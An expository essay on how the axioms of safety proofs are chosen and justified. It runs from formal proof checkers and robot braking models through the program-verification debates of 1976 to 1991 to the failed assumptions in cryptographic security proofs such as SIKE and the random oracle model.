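# Choosing and justifying the axioms behind safety proofs for AI systems

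## What a safety proof takes for granted

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system, such as a robot, a compiler or an AI model, will never do certain harmful things. Engineers have written such proofs for operating systems and collision-avoidance software, and some researchers now want them for advanced AI. Every safety proof relies on axioms, which are statements it uses without proving, such as that the rules of logic are sound, that the chip adds correctly, that the brakes work, or that nobody has tampered with the sensors. Engineers more often call these assumptions, and the two words mean the same thing here.

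A safety proof guarantees its conclusion only if all its axioms hold. If one is false, the system can still hurt someone even when the proof contains no mistakes. So it matters a great deal who picks the axioms and what justifies them.

### Formal proofs and the trusted base

Mathematicians usually skip the steps in a proof that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (Hales, 2014) defines a formal proof as one that has been verified from first principles, generally with a computer. People write these proofs in a proof assistant, a program that helps them build the argument and passes every step to a proof checker. The checker's trusted core, called the kernel, is deliberately small. In HOL Light, the proof assistant that Hales describes, the kernel is about 400 lines of code, and the logic has ten basic rules of inference and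 three mathematical axioms, one of which is that something infinite exists. Bugs elsewhere in a proof assistant do little harm, because nothing counts as a theorem until the kernel accepts it.

In computer science, the "trusted base" is everything that must be assumed correct, without proof, for a verified claim to hold. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to John Rushby's 1981 work on computer security. It also gives a later breakdown of the trusted base for verified software, which consists of the formal models of parts of the system (such as the processor), the parts that have no formal model (often the operating system), and the tools that check the proof.

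A recent case from pure mathematics shows how short the list of assumptions can be. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day later, without anyone needing to read all the code, on four grounds: the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the three axioms it uses, all standard in Lean: two statements that imply each other count as equal, one may pick a member from any non-empty collection, and equivalent objects become equal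 once grouped together. The Riemann hypothesis is only about numbers, whereas a safety proof for an AI system can also depend on assumptions about the physical world, such as that the hardware is undamaged.

A safety proof is about a system that acts, so it needs a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do, and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to carry quantitative safety guarantees. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, they add a verifier, which is the program or procedure that shows the system meets its specification, given the world model. Most of the trouble in this subject comes from taking the world model as given.

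### A robot that brakes for a wall

For example, a robot rolls towards a wall at 2 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by at least 2 m/s every second (2 m/s²). The specification requires it to stop within 1 metre of where the brakes engage.

The proof is short. If the robot brakes at a constant rate a from speed v, its speed after t seconds is v − at, which reaches zero at t = v/a. The distance covered is the area under that falling line, a triangle of height v and base v/a:

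d = ½ × v × (v/a) = v²/2a = 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre

Harder braking only shortens the distance. So the robot stops within 1 metre.

The brakes and the tyres' grip both limit how hard a vehicle can brake, and grip depends on the friction coefficient of the surface, as *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) explains for cars. Suppose someone mops the floor, and the wet surface allows a deceleration of only 1 m/s². The robot now needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the wall is 1 metre away, the robot hits it at about 1.4 m/s.

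The proof is still valid, and a proof checker would still accept it. The theorem says that the robot stops within 1 metre if it brakes at 2 m/s² or better, but the robot could not brake that hard on the mopped floor.

Serious proofs about robots have the same shape with more terms in it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover to show that a robot among stationary obstacles never collides if it accelerates or picks a new curve only while its distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds

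v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where b is the braking power, A the maximum acceleration and ε the longest time the robot can take between two control decisions. The term v²/2b is the metre from the simple proof. The rest pays for the worst case, in which the robot speeds up for the whole interval ε before it can react. With A and b both at 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the rule asks for 1.42 metres. On a floor that holds both braking and acceleration to 1 m/s², it asks for 2.41.

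This theorem still holds after the floor is mopped because it leaves b as a symbol, but the number that an engineer put in for b is now wrong. Leaving b as a symbol is useful because people can see exactly which quantity to measure, though somebody still has to measure it.

### Five layers of axioms

The axioms in even this small robot's safety proof come from quite different sources, and someone who can vouch for one may know nothing about another.

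| Layer | An example for the braking robot |
|---|---|
| Logic | The rules of inference never lead from true statements to a false one |
| Hardware and compiler | The chip executes the braking code as its programmer wrote it |
| Outside world | The floor allows braking of at least 2 m/s² |
| Attacker | Nobody can feed the distance sensor false readings |
| Specification | "Harm" means that the robot touches something while it is moving |

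The logic is the best guarded of the things a safety proof takes for granted. The kernel that checks proofs is small, and people can write more than one version of it. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the practice of running a Lean proof through several separate checkers, in the hope that a bug in one is absent from the others.

Hardware is harder to describe precisely. Hales points out that even a flawless proof checker's kernel depends on a compiler, an operating system and a physical machine. Stray particles flip bits in memory, at a rate that depends partly on the computer's altitude.

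Axioms about the outside world tend to come in long, mundane lists. *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA report (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017), gives one for a toy example, an automatic gearbox that learns when to shift. The report assumes that the car only moves forward and never climbs a slope steeper than 20%, that the engine can handle 1,000 to 6,000 revolutions per minute, and that the sensors are accurate to within 5% and never fail.

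The same list includes the assumption that no adversarial forces are working against the algorithm. That is reasonable for a toy gearbox, but it assumes away a great deal for a system that someone has reason to attack. Cryptographers have to replace it with precise statements about what an attacker can do, including hardness assumptions, which are unproved claims that no efficient method solves a given problem. Attackers matter even in proof checking. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs in the checker. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

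The specification is the statement to be proved, but it also involves an assumption, as an axiom does. Anyone who relies on the proof assumes that the formal statement captures what they care about, and no checker tests that. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. It writes Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines of code: for whole numbers a, b and c and any n of 3 or more, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean compiles the statement without error, but the statement is false because these numbers include zero in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

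For robots, the argument is over what counts as harm. Mitsch and colleagues compare several definitions. "Passive safety" requires the robot to be standing still whenever a collision happens, so it may stop suddenly in front of a vehicle that cannot avoid hitting it. "Passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. To prove this stronger property, they had to assume a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for everyone else, axioms that passive safety does not need.

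### False, contradictory or incomplete

Responsibility-sensitive safety, a method for proving that a self-driving car drives safely, splits the safety theorem into a lemma that the car is safe if road users comply with the rules and an assumption that they do comply. All the proof effort goes into the lemma, and the assumption is left unproved. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), which builds on the method, concedes that the assumption may be false and that the safety proof would then be less valuable.

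The obvious remedy is to assume the worst case, but it isn't always clear which case is worst. A low estimate of friction is cautious for the robot's own brakes. When one car follows another, though, underestimating the leader's friction is dangerous, because the leader can stop in less space than the model predicts and the follower will have left too small a gap.

Axioms can also contradict one another. If they imply both a statement and its negation, they imply every statement.

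1. P is true, so "P or Q" is true.
2. But P is also false, so for "P or Q" to be true, Q must be true.

Contradictory axioms can be used to prove any statement, including both "the robot never hits anyone" and "the robot always hits someone". A contradiction can go unnoticed when the axioms come from separate documents that nobody has compared. For example, one document might state that the floor always allows braking at 2 m/s² or more, and another that the floor is sometimes wet and then allows at most 1 m/s². Given both axioms, a checker will accept a proof that the robot stops within a millimetre, and each step of the proof will be valid. If an axiom is false but consistent with the others, the theorem still holds in some possible world, perhaps one with drier floors, whereas no possible world satisfies contradictory axioms. People look for contradictions by trying to derive an absurdity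 such as 0 = 1. Deriving one proves that the axioms are contradictory, but failing to derive one doesn't prove that they are consistent.

The remaining defect is that the axioms, though all true, are too weak or leave out something that matters. It is the easiest defect to overlook because no axiom is false. When the axioms are too weak, the proof often fails, and its author has to find the missing axiom. Mitsch and colleagues note, for example, that safety couldn't be proved without an upper limit on the robot's reaction time, since the controller might never run.

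An omission gives no such warning. On a dry floor, the robot does brake at 2 m/s², so the 1-metre theorem and its axiom are both true. But the theorem measures distance only from the moment the brakes engage. If the controller needs 0.1 seconds to react, the robot rolls another 20 centimetres at steady speed before it starts to brake. Anyone who reads "stops within 1 metre" as "safe 1 metre from a wall" will let the robot hit the wall. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) acknowledges a similar simplification in its robot model, noting that with more realistic obstacles, which must slow down gradually, the robot would have to allow for their braking distance too.

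The same problem occurs in mathematics. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in the autumn of 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code in about 38 of those cases does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose a proof rests on 50 axioms and each is 99.9% likely to be true. How far can anyone trust the guarantee?

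The proof shows that if all 50 hold, the guarantee holds. So whenever the guarantee fails, at least one axiom must be false. That gives a simple bound:

chance that the guarantee fails ≤ chance that axiom 1 is false + … + chance that axiom 50 is false

If each of 50 axioms has a 0.001 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. The axioms therefore support only 95% confidence in the guarantee, even though each looked close to certain. Reducing that bound to one in a million would require the average axiom to have at most a one in 50 million chance of being false.

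The bound holds whether or not the axioms are independent. If a square of area 1 represents all the ways the world might be, and each of fifty axioms is false on a patch of area 0.001, the patches cover at most 0.05 of the square, and less if they overlap. The chance that all the axioms hold is therefore at least 95%. It is about 95.1% (0.999⁵⁰) if the axioms are independent, and 99.9% if they are always true or false together.

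Adding the probabilities that each axiom is false gives an upper bound on the probability that at least one is false, even when the axioms depend on each other, as real ones do. Van Wesel and Goodloe give the example of a sensor that is 95% accurate only within a certain temperature range. A wrong assumption about the weather can then invalidate an assumption about the hardware, which can in turn invalidate one about the learning algorithm. Arguments from redundancy are far more fragile when failures are linked. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system with two redundant components, each failing at most one time in n. Together they fail at most one time in n² if the failures are independent. If fog can blind both sensors at once, that figure no longer follows, but the bound from adding probabilities still holds.

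The sum also has limits. It needs an estimate of how likely each axiom is to be false, and for many axioms about people or attackers nobody has a good one. It covers only the listed axioms, so it leaves out the risk that the specification omits something that matters. It can also be badly wrong when the axioms contradict each other. At least one of them must then be false, so their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%. An engineer who rates each of 50 contradictory axioms as 99.9% likely to be true gets a total of only 5%, and will not find the mistake by looking at the axioms one at a time.

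### Why a proof cannot establish its own premises

Some of the axioms can themselves be proved. Verifying the compiler, for example, shrinks the trusted base. But the new proof has its own axioms, such as assumptions about the processor, and the chain of proofs has to end somewhere. Nor can an axiom be justified by an argument that assumes it, because that argument is valid whether or not the axiom is true.

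Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency, so such a proof would be no evidence anyway. This limit applies to proof checkers. Researchers have used HOL Light to verify HOL Light's own kernel, but they had to add an axiom about very large infinite collections, stronger than anything in the system under test. Hales warned of "the evident dangers of self-justification", but was reassured that other proof assistants had rechecked the result. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can never accept a false one. Those proofs hold relative to set theory, as the Lean and Mathlib communities state. Mathematicians are much better off relying on a theory that people have been trying to break for a century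 than on a new and complicated program, but they are still assuming that the theory is sound.

A proof cannot establish that an axiom about the physical world is true, because a proof only relates descriptions to other descriptions. This limit is unrelated to Gödel's theorems. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification can find every error in a model or show that there are none, but cannot show whether the model is realistic. The evidence that a robot can brake at 2 m/s² on a given floor comes from driving a robot across it, braking and measuring the skid. That evidence covers only the floors tested, as wet as they were that day.

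## 1976 to 1991: early disputes over what program proofs show

Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed how to prove things about a small program in the 1940s, as McCarthy recalls in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), and Robert Floyd gave the method its general form in 1967. Two years later Tony Hoare published axioms for deducing what a program does from its text. Hoare called programming an exact science, and many of the disputes over the next two decades were about whether it could be one.

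### Errors in programs that came with proofs

The early failures of program proofs were ordinary mistakes. In 1969 Peter Naur published a program of about 25 lines that breaks text into lines, with an informal argument that it was correct. A reviewer soon found an error. Ralph London found three more, fixed them and gave a formal proof of the new version. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart found three further errors that London had missed despite his proof. One was that the program might never print the last word.

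In *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies* (1976), Gerhart and Lawrence Yelowitz reported more errors in a variety of published programs, many of which served as model examples of rigorous specification and proof. Some of the errors were in the specifications. They wanted to keep using proofs, and pointed out that mathematicians make mistakes too. They also wanted a more realistic view of the new methods alongside older ones such as testing.

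### Why anyone believes a theorem

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that people trust mathematics, even though mathematicians are fallible, because other mathematicians catch the errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. They described a proof as a message to other mathematicians, who come to believe the theorem if it survives as its author tries the proof on colleagues, referees read it, and others restate it, generalise it and use it in their own work.

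De Millo and colleagues argued that nobody reads and discusses program proofs the way mathematicians read and discuss proofs of theorems, because program proofs are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". No one will ever read the proof, so anyone who believes it does so on blind faith. They added that the verifier would never return "VERIFIED" for a real program.

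That prediction was wrong. Engineers have since verified a working operating system kernel, with 480,000 lines of specifications and proofs by 2014, according to Ringer and colleagues. The argument about readers was also weaker than it looked, since a small proof checker can test every step, however tedious the proof is. An example from the 1979 paper supports using a checker. Two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results and swapped proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's proof. A third team's proof eventually supported the American result. If someone had been able to write both proofs formally, a checker would have identified the faulty proof and the step where it failed.

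Their points about premises have held up much better. The requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to get from one to the other without a proof. The specification may also be enormous. The French National Railroad's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A specification is a useful check on a program only if people derive the two independently, but in practice, when a program fails, programmers revise one in light of the other.

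De Millo and colleagues also worried that confidence in verification would lead designers to leave out safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they reasoned that verified programs should not have any. De Millo and colleagues called this the Titanic effect. If one of the axioms used to verify such a program is false and the program fails as a result, it has no means of handling the error.

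Some readers were delighted, including Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing. He wrote in a letter to the editor (1979) that the paper was the first article in the journal he had enjoyed since 1973, and that it explained why he need not look for formal proofs. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on such proofs, later summarized his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979) as saying that the paper made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions from them. He thought this was because it compared sensible engineering without verification to a version of verification that only its most naive proponents believed in, though he conceded that there were quite a few such proponents.

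### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Officers doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The station's radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the rising moon.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) thought a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm, because the program behaved correctly according to its model, which did not include the moon. He pictured the model as standing between the computer system and the world. Logicians have a good theory of how programs relate to models, but nobody, he wrote, has a theory of how models relate to the world, and a proof of correctness does not address that relationship.

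Such a proof shows that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". His example is a program for factoring numbers that satisfies its specification without doing what its author wanted. The specification requires the program to take a number C and return numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets this specification, types in 14 and gets back 1 and 14. They then change the specification to rule out 1, and the next version satisfies it by returning −1 and −14.

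Simulation cannot settle whether a program's model fits the world, because a simulation relies on the same sort of model. Smith thought that only real-world use could test the fit. This was a problem for the missile defence system that the United States was then planning, which would need at least ten million lines of code and could not be tested in real use without a nuclear war.

Smith overstated his case a little. Engineers do compare models with measurements, and he himself describes a robot that uses its sensors to learn whether it has grasped a wheel. But measurements only help with quantities that someone has thought to include in the model. A team could have measured the Thule radar's range and accuracy for years without noticing that their model left out the moon.

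### Fetzer's argument

Smith's complaint was about what lies outside the computer. The philosopher James Fetzer argued that the computer is part of the physical world too, in *Program Verification* (1988). The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Deduction gives certainty only about what follows from axioms. It can settle questions about abstract things, such as an algorithm or an idealised machine that obeys its axioms by definition.
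2. A program that someone runs is a cause. It makes a physical machine do things.
3. People learn how physical machines behave from experience. "This instruction adds two numbers" is true by definition of an idealised machine, but for a real chip it needs evidence.
4. So a proof about a running program is only as certain as the evidence for its axioms. Fetzer called this "relative" verification, as opposed to "absolute".
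5. Therefore no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform. Such a guarantee is "not even a theoretical possibility".

In the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, ten verification researchers (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the editors for printing it. They mainly objected that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since nobody claimed absolute certainty. Fetzer replied that Hoare had claimed it.

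Hoare's words mostly support the ten. In a passage that Rapaport quotes in *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), Hoare wrote that once people had established the correctness of program, compiler and hardware, their confidence would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Hoare thereby conceded much of Fetzer's step 3. But he also expected people to establish all three "with mathematical certainty", and Fetzer was right that this is impossible for physical hardware. The mathematician Richard Dudley noticed that Fetzer had also quoted Hoare selectively, including a later passage that calls computers "mathematical machines" but leaving out what comes next, where Hoare admits that "all the actual evidence is against" such principles.

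The ten also objected that researchers were already verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer answered that those are physical things as well. He was right, but his answer leaves out why the work is useful. It shrinks the trusted base, and the axioms that remain are easier to test.

William Bevier and two colleagues extended this line of argument to the lowest level, the single logic gate. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports their argument that real gates don't always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but that the gap is small enough not to matter, and that anyone who denies all connection between the two would have to give up physics. This works as a defence of proofs about hardware because people have a great deal of experience with gates, which is the empirical support that Fetzer asked for. But it doesn't address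 Thule, where the gates could all have been working perfectly.

The logician Jon Barwise thought both sides kept confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. He argued that proofs about programs are applied mathematics, so if Fetzer's argument defeated them, it would also defeat every theorem about a bridge or a planet. Barwise then separated the question of whether a program carries out its algorithm from the question of whether that algorithm is the right one. The first is about computers, which people build and understand rather well. The second depends on the surroundings and the users, and he wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling those. His reply seems the most successful because it accepts Fetzer's logic, rejects his pessimism about program proofs, and agrees with Smith that the serious doubt is about whether the algorithm is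 the right one.

Ladkin (2019) gave a much shorter reply in *Fetzer*. If a specification is true whatever happens, one step of logic proves that any program meets it. This refutes the claim that nobody can verify a program, but it doesn't refute step 5, because a specification that everything satisfies guarantees nothing about performance.

By February 1990 the two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. In an online discussion, Fetzer (1990) wrote in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* that formal proofs cannot conclusively guarantee performance, but he accepted that they should be one of several methods for assessing reliability. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with him, found almost nothing to disagree with.

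Ralph Johnson, another participant, objected that testing gives no certainty either, and gave an example where he thought proof does better. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had killed patients, supposedly by emitting too much power. Johnson said he would have put a check in the one subroutine that turns the power on, so that he would know the program could never set a fatal power level. Nancy Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accidents, replied that the machine had in fact released the correct radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced it before it reached the patient. Johnson's theorem might well have been true, but it would not have protected patients when the filter was missing.

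Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, wrote in a 2020 column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Smith had made the same point in almost the same words.

### VIPER and the word "proved"

While philosophers and computer scientists argued, the British Ministry of Defence was licensing a chip that came with a proof. MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* that ordinary microprocessors are too complex to test exhaustively, so a design may always contain a bug that testing missed. The ministry's researchers at Malvern designed VIPER, the Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability, to remove that doubt. They aimed to specify the chip's behaviour formally and prove that the design met the specification.

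They described the design at several levels, from what each instruction should do down to the logic gates. Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, used HOL, a forerunner of HOL Light, to prove that the top two levels agreed. She completed only part of the proof for the next level, a model of the chip's main components. The Malvern team checked the gates with its own method, which relied heavily on simulation.

In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn explained that one can reason logically only about models of a physical chip and of its designers' intentions, not about the chip or the intentions themselves. Her former colleague Paulson, in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), remembers the paper as a well-argued critique of claims that exaggerated what people had verified. Both sides of the Fetzer quarrel cited her work. Ardis and colleagues recommended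 her VIPER report, and Fetzer praised the 1989 paper, though he admitted surprise that she had rejected his analysis.

Charter Technologies, a small English company, had invested much of its capital in VIPER technology. In 1991 it sued the ministry, alleging among other things that the claim of a mathematical proof was a misrepresentation. Reviewers working for NASA had already concluded that VIPER had undergone a lot of simulation and informal checking but not formal verification. Martyn Thomas, who ran a British software company, objected that by such a strict standard most of mathematics would count as unproved. A judge might have had to choose between these two meanings of "proof", but Charter went out of business before the case was heard.

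Even a complete proof down to the gates would have applied to the physical chip only if the factory had built what the drawings showed. But a buyer who hears that a chip has been "proved correct" will probably take this as a statement about the chip itself.

### What makes an axiom worth believing

Mathematicians can't prove their axioms either, so they have had to look for other ways to justify them. In *What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947), Kurt Gödel expected that set theory would need new axioms, and described two ways to support one. It might follow from what people already mean by "set". Or it might have so many independently checkable consequences, and clarify the subject so much, that mathematicians should accept it as they would a well-established physical theory.

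The philosopher Penelope Maddy, in *Believing the Axioms* (1988), traced both kinds of support for axioms, which she calls intrinsic and extrinsic, through the history of set theory. The axiom that two sets with the same members are the same set has intrinsic support, because it is close to being part of what the word "set" means. The axiom of choice, one of the three axioms behind the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, owes much of its acceptance to extrinsic support, because so much mathematics depends on it.

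Intrinsic support is enough for the abstract half of a program proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a stack, a store of data defined by axioms about adding and removing items. Anyone who denies that the last item in is the first one out has misunderstood the word. Such axioms need not be extra assumptions, since *Meanings as programs* (Meyer and Weber, 2025) derives the classic laws of programming from ordinary set theory. But a stack in a real computer can run out of memory, and the meaning of "stack" is not enough to work out when that will happen.

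So only part of extrinsic justification carries over to axioms about machines. De Millo and colleagues observed that people trust the equations for stress because they see bridges that stand, which is Gödel's second method applied to engineering. Mathematicians also credit an axiom for simplifying proofs and settling open questions. Assuming that "the brakes never fail" would simplify many safety proofs, but only successful predictions about real brakes are a reason to believe it.

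How widely those predictions hold depends on the machine. Barwise noted that if the world is continuous enough, axioms that are nearly true give conclusions that are nearly true. For example, if the robot's brakes slow it at 1.99 m/s² instead of 2, it stops about half a centimetre late. Software often lacks this continuity. Paulson compares testing a computer to test-driving a car that runs beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A few dozen skid tests can support an axiom about brakes across a whole range of speeds, but a few dozen runs of a program may be very little evidence of how it will handle the next input. This is a good reason to use proofs for the code and experiments for the brakes.

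## 1993 to 2025: security proofs in cryptography and the assumptions that failed

A few dozen skid tests are decent evidence about a robot's brakes because nobody is choosing the floor conditions to make the robot crash. Cryptographers write proofs about systems that people attack on purpose, so the next input may be one that an attacker spent two years looking for.

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, write that security proofs have been central to cryptography since the late 1990s. Neal Koblitz, who helped invent elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have criticised these proofs since 2004. They list four parts that every proof needs, all of which have failed in practice: an exact description of the scheme, a definition of what the attacker can do and what counts as a successful attack, assumptions (such as that factoring large numbers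 is hard), and the proof itself.

### How a reduction works

A proof that nobody can forge a digital signature would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Nobody has proved P ≠ NP, so cryptographers use a reduction instead, which is a proof that anyone who breaks the signature scheme could also solve a problem that people believe is hard.

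Full-domain hash, a signature scheme that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway analysed in 1993, has one of the simplest reductions. It uses a function f that anyone can compute but only the signer, Alice, can run backwards, and a hash function h that turns a message of any length into a random-looking number. Alice signs a message m by computing s = f⁻¹(h(m)), and Bob verifies the signature by checking that f(s) = h(m).

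Suppose that someone has a program that forges Alice's signatures. They could use it to run f backwards on any number y, without knowing Alice's secret:

1. Run the forging program and answer its requests for hashes and signatures.
2. When it requests the hash of a message, pick a random x and answer f(x), which looks as random as a real hash. If the program later requests Alice's signature on that message, answer x, which passes Bob's check.
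3. For one hash request, chosen at random in advance, answer y instead.
4. If the program forges a signature s on that particular message, then f(s) = y, and s is the number they wanted.

So if f is hard to run backwards, forging is hard too. But the argument needs a second axiom, because steps 2 and 3 let somebody make up the hash values, while a real hash function is a fixed public formula.

### What a loose reduction guarantees

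Step 3 often fails, because a program that requests q hashes forges the chosen message only about one time in q. Success therefore takes about q runs. Cryptographers call this factor of q the tightness gap, and they call a reduction tight if the gap is small.

Suppose that running f backwards takes 2¹²⁸ steps, which cryptographers call 128-bit security. An attacker can compute hashes without Alice's help, perhaps 2⁶⁰ of them. Then

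2⁶⁰ × (steps to forge) ≥ 2¹²⁸, so steps to forge ≥ 2¹²⁸ / 2⁶⁰ = 2⁶⁸

The proof guarantees only 68 bits of security. A million computers, each taking a billion steps per second, would need about ten million billion years to take 2¹²⁸ steps, but only three or four days to take 2⁶⁸. To get a 128-bit guarantee, Alice would need a function with 188-bit security, which means longer keys and slower signatures.

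This doesn't mean a 2⁶⁸ attack exists. Jean-Sébastien Coron later found a better proof for the RSA version, in which the factor is the number of signatures Alice issues. If she signs 2³⁰ messages, the guarantee rises to 98 bits, although the scheme is unchanged.

Sometimes the gap does hide a weakness. MQDSS, a signature scheme intended to resist quantum computers, came with a reduction and a claim of 128-bit security. In 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in 2⁹⁵ operations. Koblitz and Menezes point out that this attack did not contradict the reduction, which described only what happens as keys grow without limit.

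Lattice schemes are the leading replacements for older public-key encryption. A much-admired theorem relates breaking them to solving the hardest cases of a problem about grids of points. Koblitz and Menezes cite an analysis which found that, at some reasonable key sizes, the proof loses a factor of 2⁵⁰⁴ in the security it guarantees. The guarantee is then meaningless, so anyone who trusts a lattice scheme at those sizes is relying on the fact that past attacks have failed.

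### A hardness assumption: SIKE

SIKE was another scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It grew out of a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo, and by 2022 it had survived three rounds of a competition held by NIST, the US standards agency, to choose new encryption and signature schemes.

It uses elliptic curves, whose points one can add together, and isogenies, which are maps between such curves that preserve the addition. Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Each follows a secret chain of isogenies to a new curve and publishes that curve. Finding the chain between two given curves seemed hard. To reach a shared secret, though, each must also publish where their chain sends two agreed points.

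In *The Case for SIKE* (2021), Craig Costello, a member of the SIKE team, answered the complaint that SIKE's underlying problem was too new to trust. He argued that people should judge a problem by the number of years without any progress in the best attack, rather than by its age. Most famous problems lost security in their first decade. Three years after Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key cryptography in 1976, Leonard Adleman published a method that would have broken their suggested key size on the computers of the day. A single paper reduced the security of McEliece's 1978 system by a factor of 2¹¹. SIKE's problem had lost no security, and closer analysis had made it look harder than its designers first thought, so they had shortened the keys. Even Daniel Bernstein, who found SIKE frighteningly new, listed it as one of only three second-round candidates, out of 26, whose security had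 not declined.

At the end of July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack on SIDH that recovered Bob's secret key. Within days, NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* noted that the attack needed only one core of an ordinary processor. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that it took under an hour to break the weakest version of SIKE in the competition and about 20 hours to break the strongest. Costello had estimated that breaking the weakest version would take at least 2¹¹⁷ steps. Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could solve a smaller practice version, and the new attack solved it in less than five minutes.

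The attack works because Bob's secret is a number in base 3 and an attacker can check it a digit or two at a time. For each guess, the attacker uses the points that Bob published to combine two curves into a surface, then follows a chain of maps to another surface. A theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 implies that this last surface splits into two curves if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, it almost never splits, because only about 10 in every p of these surfaces do, where p is a prime more than 400 bits long. In the weakest version Bob's secret has 137 digits, and Sutherland estimates that the attacker can find it with around 300 tests instead of trying all 3¹³⁷ possibilities.

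Costello carefully estimated how much computation an attack would need, but only for general-purpose searches that ignored the published points. Sutherland notes that those points had always worried people. Costello also thought that orders of magnitude more people could sketch the lattice problem than the isogeny problem, so ten years without progress represented fewer attackers than it seemed to. The total break of SIKE also came without warning, after 11 or 12 years of essentially no progress. StatNano (2022) quotes the cryptographer Chris Peikert, who said that serious attacks usually come early, build up over several papers, or do only partial damage.

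### An idealised model: the random oracle

The reduction for full-domain hash also assumed that the hash function behaves like a random oracle, an imaginary black box that answers each new input with a fresh random value and repeats that value whenever it gets the same input. Bellare and Rogaway introduced the model in 1993, and cryptographers have used it since because it lets them prove simple, fast schemes secure. Unlike SIKE's assumption, which might have been true, this one is false of every real hash function, because a short public program determines all its outputs. The difference matters only if an attacker can exploit it.

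*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) proved that some schemes are secure in the random oracle model but can be broken whichever hash function replaces the oracle. The simplest version of the argument covers one particular hash function, f. It takes a secure scheme and adds a rule: on receiving a message m, the scheme queries the oracle on m and reveals the secret key if the answer equals f(m). A true random oracle with 256-bit answers would match f(m) on average once in 2²⁵⁶ tries, so the scheme is still secure in the model. But if a programmer uses f as the oracle, the answers always match, and anyone can get the key by sending one message.

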